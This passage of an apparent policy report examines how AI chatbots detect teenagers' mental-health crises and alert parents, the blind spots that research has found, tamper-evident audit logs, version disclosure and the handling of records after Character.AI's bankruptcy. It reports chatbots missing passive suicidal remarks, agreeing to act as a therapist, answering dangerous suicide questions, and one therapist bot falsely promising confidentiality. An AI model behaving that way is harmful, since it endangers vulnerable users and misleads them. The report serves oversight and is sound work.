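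What is practicable depends on how many reviewers the company employs. An operator with nobody on duty at night could argue that 09:00 was the earliest practicable time to read a message sent at 23:40. The duty also arises only when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so the hours before a reviewer reads the case may not count as delay. Legislators could keep the flexible wording and add a maximum, for example "as soon as practicable, and no later than two hours after the message".

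Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from publishing a limit. Newsroom America reported that Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging among other things that it had misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. But a company that had met its published limit could use its records to defend itself in such a case.

### What speed costs

The quickest way to alert parents is to skip human review. In the example used to explain detection rates, a classifier flagged 11,410 conversations in a month, and about one in eight was a real case. If every user were a teenager with a linked parent, alerting parents automatically would produce almost 10,000 false alarms a month. Some parents would soon stop reading the alerts, and some teenagers would unlink their accounts.

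Keeping the review and speeding it up costs money instead. Those 11,410 flags amount to about 16 an hour. Two reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can read 24 an hour, which is enough for the average rate but may not be enough for a peak. If flags arrived at three times the average rate between 21:00 and midnight, about 70 would be waiting by midnight, and a new one would wait almost three hours. A third reviewer through the evening and night would cut that wait to just under an hour. Response times reported by hour of the day would show this delay, which a daily average could hide.

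Two reviewers could also keep up if they spent only two minutes on each conversation. But they would have less time to tell a short story from a confession, so they would probably send more false alerts and dismiss more real cases. A better option is for reviewers to read the most serious flags first and for the company to publish separate response times for each severity level. The company could also automatically alert the parent whenever a serious flag had waited an hour, provided it made clear that nobody had reviewed the flag yet.

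Some checks are worth the delay. OpenAI defends the hours it may take to link accounts by citing the risk of connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or to someone who means harm. A reviewer also needs time to notice that a teenager fears the parent who would receive the alert. On-screen helplines carry less of this risk, so a product can show them immediately while a reviewer decides whom else to tell.

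## Known blind spots: what the system is known to miss

OpenAI's warning that its parental alerts "may not identify every concern" gives a school nothing to test or act on. An invented example of a more useful statement is: "In our September tests, the app flagged 91% of suicidal remarks at the start of a conversation and 74% after the fiftieth message." A tester could repeat that measurement. A school could ask a counsellor to check on pupils who spend whole evenings with the app, and a hospital could ask the supplier to limit the length of conversations.

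Few companies publish anything so specific. But researchers documented several blind spots in 2025 and 2026, including some that the companies had already admitted.

### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The company wrote that ChatGPT might refer a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI published this after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who used ChatGPT during acute crises. Schools could learn from the disclosure that long conversations are riskier, but not how many messages it takes for the replies to get worse or how much worse they get.

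That October, Common Sense Media (2025) reported finding the same weakness in its own tests. Four days later, OpenAI announced that its latest models had "maintained over 95% reliability" in a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI didn't define reliability or state how long the conversations were. The accompanying chart covers only requests for self-harm instructions, and a model could refuse all of these and still overlook a user who gradually loses hope.

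Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, ran conversations of up to 20 turns between 50 simulated patients and three models (DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) to measure when replies go wrong. When the patients followed a planned path whatever the model replied, the models overstepped a boundary in 87% of conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted to the replies, this happened in 88% of conversations, on average at turn 4.6. About half of the breaches were promises that everything would be fine. Such promises are bad practice with an anxious patient, but making them is different from missing a suicidal patient, so these figures are a reason to test long conversations but don't show how often models miss crises.

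Replies can get worse even in a short conversation. In *TAF-MED* (2026), a test with simulated users who said they intended to treat themselves, 61% of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer became unsafe within two follow-up messages.

There is also evidence that detection can stay accurate in longer conversations. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a detector that works outside the chat model and reads each message together with all the earlier ones. Most of the team work for Sword Health, which developed the detector. In simulated conversations labelled by psychologists, it caught 87% of self-harm cases in conversations of up to ten turns, 91% in those of 11 to 18 turns, and all of them in longer ones. Only 47 conversations were in the longest group, which the researchers accept is too few for a firm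 conclusion, and a teenager who chats all evening could easily send more messages than those conversations contained. In 21% of the dangerous conversations, the detector raised its first flag at least two turns later than the psychologists did. Even so, schools need results by conversation length, and other suppliers could publish them in the same form.

A disclosure should also state which part of the product gets worse. OpenAI's admission about long conversations was about the model's replies. If a separate classifier controls the crisis banner, either the banner or the replies might get worse while the other keeps working.

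OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and that ChatGPT can use later in serious cases. OpenAI had the notes scored for accuracy, and they received 4.34 out of 5. They should help with risk that builds up over several chats, but OpenAI has published only relative improvements.

### Indirect remarks

Hanson describes a test in which a user wrote of wondering about death lately, without any thought of a method or time. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Hanson calls the difference between explicit and passive statements a "critical gap" in detection.

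A model can recognise a crisis and still reply badly, so an auditor who tests only recognition will miss this failure. In *Between Help and Harm*, all the models had trouble responding to indirect or ambiguous messages, even ones they could correctly label as a crisis.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) used documented cases of harm to simulate conversations at successive stages of a crisis. The first two stages, when people mostly hint at their distress, accounted for 54.8% of the harmful replies. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of 11 studies, concludes that general-purpose chatbots systematically misjudge intermediate levels of risk. Both findings suggest that a school should worry most about pupils who are not yet in obvious danger.

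Some newer models do recognise passive remarks as signs of risk. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a test run in which a simulated teenage girl told four chatbots that she was tired of everything. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in her first message and asked about her safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro later interpreted her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions without referring her for help. One run can't establish how often this happens. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, reports that in some studies most chatbots did offer crisis resources when testers imitated teenagers' indirect language. A supplier should therefore publish results for its own product and version, because a general warning that chatbots miss passive remarks may no longer apply to that product.

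The closest thing to a prior disclosure came in August 2025, when OpenAI admitted that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing" and so fails to block content. The company didn't say which kinds of message this affected, so a school could not have worked out whether they included remarks like the 15-year-old's, that nobody would mind if she were gone.

Some misses are deliberate. A deployer may decide to show helplines after a passive remark but not to alert a parent, because alerts would produce too many false alarms. This choice is defensible, but parents need to know about it as much as they would about an error.

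### Conditions other than suicide risk

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab ran the best-known test of other conditions, which took four months, according to *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025). *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, November 2025) covers four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI) and 13 conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The testers used teenage accounts where the company offered them, and tried both single, explicit messages and longer conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually.

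All four chatbots generally responded well to explicit statements about suicide. They were much worse at recognising the other conditions, particularly in longer conversations. When a tester who had already described symptoms of psychosis claimed to have invented a tool that predicts the future, Gemini asked enthusiastically how it worked. Claude was the best at connecting scattered symptoms, but at first it mistook signs of an eating disorder for a digestive problem.

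The findings are qualitative, so a school can't use them to estimate how often a chatbot misses psychosis. They do show which risks a school needs staff to watch for. For example, alerts designed for suicide risk may not flag a pupil who hasn't slept for two days and feels invincible.

OpenAI had disclosed almost exactly that weakness three months earlier. Its August post conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger when a user who has gone two nights without sleep believes he can drive around the clock, but it gave no figures. OpenAI published the August version's results on such conversations only in October, when it announced the replacement. It reported that the updated model complied with the company's rules in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the August version.

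Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT after the October update and found that it suggested talking to a trusted adult more often but had improved little at recognising conditions beyond explicit crises. OpenAI's results and the psychiatrists' could both be right, because OpenAI's automated grader compared replies with the company's rules, while the psychiatrists wanted the chatbot to notice the illness and convey urgency. A reply that gently recommends talking to an adult might satisfy OpenAI's rules and still fail the psychiatrists' test.

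### Languages other than English

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared how people and AI models rated the urgency of 100 crisis scenarios translated into 29 languages. People's ratings were consistent across languages, but the models' ratings of a single scenario sometimes ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". The study covers crisis response in general, not mental health in particular, but a classifier with the same fault could alert one pupil's parents and miss the same message from a classmate writing in another language.

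There is little evidence about distress itself. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) tests the detection of depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai, and describes itself as the first multilingual evaluation of its kind. All 11 studies in the review of suicide risk assessment came from high-income countries. Cheng and colleagues found significantly more boundary breaches in Chinese than in English.

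*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in widely used ones, even when users weren't trying to provoke it. The review also describes a newer moderation tool that covers 119 languages, but notes that such tools rely heavily on safety data machine-translated from English. A Bengali-speaking teenager may not express despair in the phrases an English speaker would use, so the number of languages a tool covers is a poor guide to how well it works in any one of them.

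The gap between languages is also hard to measure. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an automated grader's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of ten languages. If an automated grader scored a company's product at 90% in English and 86% in Thai, the difference might come entirely from the grader.

The list of weaknesses in OpenAI's August 2025 post doesn't include language, although the post mentions plans to add local helplines. A deployer that hasn't tested its system in a language could at least say so.

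### Voice, images and other companies' products

*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 scripted conversations with one OpenAI voice model, each run once with spoken replies and once with text. In the last of seven turns, the simulated user asked the model to be a therapist or to check in every day. The model agreed in 58% of the spoken conversations and 63% of the written ones, so voice was no worse on this measure. But as the model answered that request, its voice became faster, lower and quieter, which an auditor who read only the transcript would miss. Nobody knows whether this affects people in distress. The model's accuracy on medical exam questions was also 3.4 percentage points lower by voice than by text, or 5.1 points lower when the wording of the question expressed fear. The researchers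 work for Microsoft, which sells access to the model.

Spoken replies are much shorter than written ones. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares how four models respond by voice and by text to a user who reports an injury after a conflict. It argues that a short reply can't include everything a longer one does, such as sympathy, a warning and a clear instruction to get help. Someone who is hurt may be unable to type, so a tester should check the voice version separately.

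When a user sends an image, the danger may be visible only in the picture. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes harmless-looking messages sent with pictures that contain signs of self-harm. Models either overlooked the signs or failed to take them into account. In *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), which covers everyday hazards rather than distress, the best of 18 models responded safely in only 57.2% of unsafe cases. OpenAI's August 2025 post doesn't list voice or image input among ChatGPT's weaknesses.

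Schools and hospitals that buy from smaller suppliers face a further gap. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent each of 30 questions about suicide to five models 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the interface that other companies build on. The models directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% through the interface. The researchers added no instructions or safeguards of their own, so the rate for a careful supplier's product would probably fall between these two rates.

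### What a register entry should contain

A deployer could keep a register of these weaknesses, much like the hazard logs that English health suppliers keep, but with measured effects instead of ratings. An invented entry might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | Passive suicidal remarks after the 50th message of a conversation. English text, version 4.2 |
| Measured effect | The app flagged 182 of 200 test remarks (91%, interval 86% to 94%) in the first ten messages, and 148 of 200 (74%, interval 68% to 80%) after the 50th |
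| Date found | 14 September 2026 |
| Interim safeguard | Since 21 September, a reviewer reads every conversation of more than 50 messages by a user under 18 within 12 hours. Schools should not rely on alerts alone for these users |
| Owner | Head of clinical safety, with a direct telephone number for customers |
| Retest date | 14 December 2026, or before version 4.3 if that is earlier |
| Not yet tested | Other languages, voice and images |

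An outside tester could repeat the measurement with new remarks, and could check the safeguard by looking in the deployer's records for a review of each long conversation within 12 hours. If there is no result by 14 December, the school can call the named owner. When the deployer fixes the weakness, it should keep the entry and add the new figures, so that customers can see how long the problem lasted.

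A register can list only the weaknesses that somebody has found. A company that never tested its product in Spanish would have no entry for Spanish, so its register would look better than that of a company that tested in Spanish and found a problem.

### Why companies stay silent

A dated entry proves that the company knew about the blind spot, so if a pupil came to harm in November, the family's lawyer would quote the entry from September. According to Hanson, California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue under their chatbot laws. But an entry with a working safeguard is good evidence that the company acted responsibly, and a court may order a company to hand over its internal test results even if it hasn't published them. Legislators could give companies more reason to publish entries by limiting their use as evidence against a company that had applied its safeguard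 and retested on time.

Competition may discourage disclosure more than lawsuits do. A supplier that lists six weaknesses could lose a contract to one that lists none because it never tested for any. Buyers can prevent this by asking every bidder for test results under the same conditions, such as long conversations and each language their pupils speak, and by treating a missing result as a bad one.

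Some users might also exploit published blind spots. A teenager who knew that detection weakens after 50 messages could wait until then to write about her plans, so the company could share the exact number, like a classifier's threshold, only with customers and auditors. OpenAI evidently considered it safe to publish the general weakness, since it said publicly in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

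If a supplier doesn't disclose a known weakness, the school will plan as though it didn't exist. The school might decide it doesn't need a Spanish-speaking counsellor because the software monitors everyone, when the supplier knows the software works badly in Spanish. The supplier avoids embarrassment, but the school then has to explain to parents why nobody noticed a problem.

Companies also object that outside tests soon go out of date. After the November 2025 assessment, Meta told Klein that the testing came before it "introduced important updates". This objection is reasonable, because products change quickly. In October 2025, Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's alerts to parents often took more than 24 hours to arrive. A year later, in the test with one teenage account in each of four countries, two of the parent accounts received them within 15 minutes. OpenAI had a different objection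 to the November assessment, which was that it didn't reflect safeguards such as parental notifications. Common Sense Media had explicitly excluded those.

But a company can make this objection to any test, and outsiders can't tell whether an update fixed the problem or made it worse. With a dated register, Meta could have replied by giving the date of its update, the version number and a new result for each condition the psychiatrists had criticised. A company that changes its test, as OpenAI expects to do, should run the old and new tests on the same version of its product at least once, so that customers can tell whether a better result comes from a better product or an easier test.

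## Logs and version records: showing what ran and what it did

In the October 2026 test of ChatGPT's alerts, two of the four parent accounts received no alerts. Brinsa notes that nobody outside OpenAI can see which conversations reached a reviewer. A good log would show whether the alerts failed at the classifier, during review or in delivery.

### An invented log

An auditor who wants to reconstruct one incident needs a log with these fields:

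- the time of each event, from a single clock
- the versions of the app, model, classifier and written policy
- the trigger category, with the classifier's score and threshold
- what the product did, including the chatbot's reply
- the reviewer's decision
- the delivery status of any alert

For the 15-year-old in the opening example, the log might look like this.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
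| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 301 | 23:40:00 | Message received | App 4.2, model version 0811; account has a linked parent |
| 302 | 23:40:02 | Message flagged | Classifier 7, policy 12; suicidal thoughts, highest severity; score 0.81, threshold 0.75 |
| 303 | 23:40:04 | Banner displayed | National helplines |
| 304 | 00:05:00 | Case opened | Reviewer 8 |
| 305 | 00:09:30 | Serious risk confirmed | Reviewer 8 orders an alert to the parent |
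| 307 | 00:24:20 | Text message sent | Second attempt |
| 308 | 00:25:00 | Text message delivered | Phone company's receipt |

The case waited almost 25 minutes for a reviewer, who then took four and a half minutes to decide. Nearly 15 more minutes passed before the deployer sent the text that reached the girl's mother. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait for review but not the deployer's delay in sending the text.

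The log's entry numbers jump from 305 to 307. Entry 307 is a second attempt, so the missing entry probably recorded a failed first attempt. The auditor can ask the phone company whether it received a message at about 00:10, and which phone number it was for. If the company has no record of a message, the fault was probably in the deployer's own software. Someone may have deleted the entry, and the auditor can't rule that out from the log alone.

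Other omissions leave no gap in the numbering. This log doesn't include the chatbot's reply, so the auditor can't tell what appeared next to the banner. In the October test of ChatGPT, some harmful answers came with crisis resources attached, and a log that recorded only the resources would have looked fine. The log also begins at 23:40, although the girl had already been writing for half an hour. The auditor could use the scores of her earlier messages to see whether any had come close to the threshold, and a deployer can log those scores without storing the messages.

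### Detecting later edits

A deployer that controls its own log could add an invented entry 306 or change a time from 00:05 to 23:50. Chained hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short string of characters. Changing one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second record that produces the same string.

The software first calculates the hash of each entry. It then combines that hash with the previous link in the chain and hashes the result:

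link 305 = hash(link 304 + hash of entry 305)

If someone changes entry 304, its hash changes, and so does every link after it. The deployer could recalculate the whole chain, since it owns the computers. To make this detectable, it can send the latest link every hour to someone it doesn't control, such as a school district. The district stores a string of 64 characters that reveals nothing about any pupil. If the deployer then edited an earlier entry, its recalculated chain would no longer match the district's copy.

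This also reduces how much an auditor has to read. The deployer first gives her only the hashes of all the month's entries, and she checks that they produce the link the district holds. She then picks 59 entry numbers at random, asks for those entries and checks that each matches its hash. If the deployer has altered 5% of the month's entries, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, as with the 59 alert tests.

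A simpler method is to deposit a full copy of the log with a third party. The copy would survive even if the deployer deleted its own or went out of business. But the third party would then hold the sensitive records too, so thieves could steal them from either place.

Neither method shows that an entry was true when the deployer wrote it. Suppose an employee notices at 00:50 that nobody has opened a case and enters a review time of 00:05. If the deployer sends its next link at 01:00, the false entry will pass every later check. Hourly deposits leave up to an hour to backdate an entry, so more frequent deposits are better.

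A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the software had skipped the failed text message and numbered the next entry 306, the log would show no gap. The auditor still needs someone else's records, such as a tester's notes or the phone company's receipts. If the deployer licenses its model, the auditor can also compare the logs with the developer's bills, and should ask questions if the deployer logged 900,000 exchanges in a month but the developer charged it for a million.

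### Which version was running?

Entry 301 in the invented log includes a model version, but a deployer that licenses its model knows only what the developer tells it about the version. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model that users get. They call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the company doesn't disclose it.

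They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 29 questions. They also scored seven hosts, which run models for customers, on four questions specific to hosting. One researcher scored them using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

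They then tried to trace each company's latest safety evaluation to the model on sale. They required an exact identifier for the version tested, continued access to that version, and enough detail about the methods for someone else to repeat the evaluation.

| What the company provides | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
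| A documented way for customers to stay on an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version tested, named in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| The exact version behind its own chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A public way to confirm that the model it serves is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Anthropic was the partial exception, because it identified the version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

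A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Two homework tutors could both truthfully claim to run on GPT-5 and still respond differently to a distressed pupil if they use different hosts, because Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service for developers lacks.

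These results show that proof is missing, not that companies serve models they haven't tested. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it, and note that a fragile claim may still be true. Abraham and Bucknall's scores also depend on one person's reading of the documents. The zeros are more reliable than the totals because a single counterexample would have overturned a zero.

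The most worrying result for schools is probably that none of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which exact version its users are talking to. A school that tests a chatbot in September can't tell from the company's documents whether it has the same model in November.

### When a company should disclose a change

Laws often require a new evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own duty.

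| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The model's refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change by more than a set amount | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, although the model's name is the same | Update the documentation |
| Component | The company changes the system prompt, a classifier or the rules for which model answers which user | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

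The component trigger matters most for a safety protocol, because much of the response to a crisis depends on software around the model. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's score on conversations about suicide and self-harm fell from 94% to 60% without the consumer application's system prompt. A supplier could cause a drop of that size by deleting a few paragraphs of instructions, without changing the model's version number.

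Under Adam's Law, an operator needs a new risk assessment only if an update materially changes the chatbot, and could easily decide that a small prompt edit doesn't. Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger leaves less room for that judgement because any edit counts.

The duty could be light, although companies would object that they change prompts and classifiers constantly and that full disclosure would help people get round them. An entry such as "12 September, 14:00: crisis classifier 7 replaced by classifier 8" would be enough for a school to know that it should repeat its seeded tests, without revealing how either classifier works. The other two triggers need thresholds that nobody has yet calibrated. Abraham and Bucknall also accept that companies might tune their models to the fixed tests and let behaviour drift elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving some only to qualified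 outsiders.

### Proving what ran with secure hardware

Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can return months later and request exactly the same software. Stable identifiers are therefore practical, but the tester still has to trust Replicate to run the deployment it displays.

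Secure hardware can reduce the need for that trust. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. In a procedure called attestation, the chip calculates a hash of the software in that area and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature.

In an attested audit, the deployer loads its model, system prompt and classifier into the sealed area, and the auditor loads her test conversations. This keeps the model hidden from the auditor and the tests hidden from the deployer. The chip runs the tests and signs the results together with the hashes of everything it loaded. Later, the servers that answer real users produce signed hashes too. If these match the hashes from the audit, the product is running the software that the auditor tested.

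The method has several limits. It covers only what is inside the sealed area, so it can't show whether a reviewer read a case or a text message arrived. If the crisis classifier runs on another server, the hash doesn't cover it either. The user's app has to check the signature every time it connects, or the deployer could send some users to different software. Any update changes the hash, so a company that updates weekly would need weekly audits or a rule about which changes are too minor to need one. Even with a valid signature, test results are weak evidence of safety if the test was only 20 easy questions.

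Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted secret keys from them, and the deployer or its cloud company always has physical access. Even so, faking an attestation would be much harder than changing a version number in a document. Until suppliers offer attestation, a school can use a simpler safeguard by writing a contract that requires notice of every change to the model, prompt or classifier, and a test account on which to repeat its tests.

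### How long companies must keep records

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. Other high-risk systems have no equivalent list, so a supplier could leave out reviewers' decisions or delivery times and argue that it had complied.

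These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in education, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards.

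Once the rules apply, the supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system, such as a school. Data protection law overrides both minimums where it requires something else. Six months is short for an investigation. If a pupil came to harm in October and her parents learned in May that she had been using a chatbot, the school might already have deleted the logs.

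Many products that publish safety protocols may fall outside these rules. The act's education category covers uses such as admissions, marking and detecting cheating in exams. Software that only scans pupils' writing for signs of self-harm doesn't clearly fit that category, and most companion chatbots probably don't count as high-risk.

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. They must keep the documentation required by the security rules for six years, but the rules set no separate period for the raw logs. These logs are mainly used to find out who opened a patient's record. They don't have to show why a sepsis alert did or didn't appear, and HIPAA doesn't apply to most companion apps.

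Adam's Law in California comes closest to requiring operators to keep evidence of a crisis. According to the text on GovBuddy, from 1 July 2027 operators must preserve records of a child's conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. They must keep the records for at least three years in a form that others can use and export. The duty begins once the operator has given notice of a credible and imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed.

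This leaves out most of the conversations the classifier missed. If the operator never flagged a conversation, it has no duty to preserve it until it learns that the child came to harm, and by then it may have deleted the record. On a literal reading, an operator that offers the child quick access to a crisis line without notifying a parent may not have given "notice". The duty is also limited to conversations and excludes scores, time stamps and reviewers' decisions. An investigator could therefore read the child's messages and the chatbot's replies but might not learn what the safety system did in between.

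| Rule | What someone must keep | Minimum period | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| HIPAA | Required security documentation | Six years | Now |
| Adam's Law, conversations | Conversations that indicate serious self-harm or risk of self-harm, after a notice or known harm | Three years | 1 July 2027 |
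| Adam's Law, audits | Documents that an auditor needs | As long as the chatbot is deployed, plus five years | First audits due by January 2029; smaller operators exempt until 2032 |

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Keeping records for years is dangerous if the company doesn't last that long, because the records can be sold. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. The assets included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The data for sale connects each chat to the user's profile and IP address. It also includes the risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged, which an auditor would want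 to see to check the safety system.

Users had some reason to expect privacy. The company's policy said it did not sell personal information for money. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) reports that a chatbot posing as a therapist told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data with the business (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026).

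A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms of sale. They objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour users' requests to delete their data, and could resell the data. The court has ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

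The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company less than three weeks old, won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will continue the service and that chat histories will transfer so users can keep using their accounts. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

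Excluding minors addresses the most serious objection, but the company can exclude only those it knows about. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could have her conversations transferred with everyone else's. Adults who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts also have a lot to lose, and the exclusion doesn't protect them.

*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. A year later, the company still held data from their accounts. Deleting the old chats would have left less data for a court to protect, but families and investigators would also have lost the best evidence of what its chatbots had told children.

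### What a safety log reveals about a user

A log can be more sensitive than the conversation it records. A girl who writes that nobody would mind if she were gone reveals something about her mood. A log entry that labels her message "suicidal thoughts, highest severity" is close to a diagnosis, and a later owner could search millions of users for it. The entry may also be wrong. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million conversations a month, three years of logs would contain about 360,000 false flags.

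People may not be able to have these entries deleted. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, with exceptions for records that another law requires. Adam's Law bars an operator from deleting a child's account while preserving records from it. This prevents a company or a frightened teenager from destroying evidence, but a girl who recovers and wants to forget the episode has to wait at least three years to have her account deleted.

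An alert that a school district saves may also become part of a pupil's education record, which parents in the United States generally have a right to inspect. A pupil who wrote about violence at home could be in danger if the parent responsible read the alert. The district therefore needs to decide who may see an alert before it saves one. Rules on access only work if the records are secure, and the screenshot links in Vancouver, Washington, lacked ordinary security.

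### Keeping less and showing less

A deployer can reduce these risks by storing events and conversations separately. It might keep the event log, which contains times, versions, scores and decisions, for three years and delete most of the conversation text after 90 days. Deleting the text won't break the hash chain if each log entry contains only a hash of the message combined with a secret random number. The random number prevents anyone from identifying a short message by guessing, and the deployer deletes it along with the message.

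Suppose the deployer of the chatbot with a million monthly conversations kept the text of flagged ones for three years and deleted the rest. It would store about 410,000 conversations instead of 36 million, but an auditor could not find the 2,700 real cases that the classifier missed in that time. The deployer could solve most of this problem by also keeping a random sample of unflagged conversations each month and deleting it as soon as an auditor had read it.

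Auditors rarely need to know who a user is. For many purposes, the deployer can give them a pseudonymised extract, in which random codes replace names and account numbers and someone other than the auditors holds the key linking codes to users. This works well for times and decisions. To check latency, for instance, an auditor needs only the minutes between events and perhaps the hour of the day, so the deployer can leave out the date. Text is harder to pseudonymise, because a message that mentions a swimming coach, a sister's illness and a street name may identify a pupil to anyone in her town.

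On-site review is safer for conversations. The auditor reads them on the deployer's premises and leaves with only counts and conclusions. Adam's Law lets operators insist on this arrangement for documents in audits under the law. The deployer could choose which conversations the auditor sees, but she can prevent this by picking the entry numbers herself and checking each conversation against a hash the deployer deposited earlier.

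None of this protects users if a new owner can read the archive. A supplier to schools could encrypt old conversations so that only the district's key can unlock them, then delete its own readable copies. If the supplier went bankrupt, the buyer couldn't read the files, but the district could still give an auditor access. Companion apps have no district to hold the key, so they would need an independent custodian with enough money to keep operating after the app's company closes.

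## Who may audit, what they may see, and what the public learns

A complete log is of little use to an outsider who has no right to see it. Customers get access rights from contracts and regulators from statutes, while outside researchers usually have no more access than an ordinary user. The table shows what each group can demand of a supplier in the United States.

| Who is asking | What they can demand | What they usually can't get |
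| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Whatever its contract includes. It can also compare alerts with its own patients' records | Other hospitals' results, or the supplier's test data |
| School district | Whatever its contract includes, often with a log of alerts about its own pupils | Other districts' results, or the supplier's test data |
| California's attorney general | A summary of each audit under Adam's Law, and the full report "for cause" | Parts that the operator redacts to protect trade secrets or privacy |
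| Auditor working under Adam's Law | All documents reasonably necessary for the audit | A right to test the live product, or to take copies away if the operator forbids it |
| Outside researcher | Nothing from the company, though public bodies may have to release their own records | Logs, reviewers' decisions and unflagged conversations |

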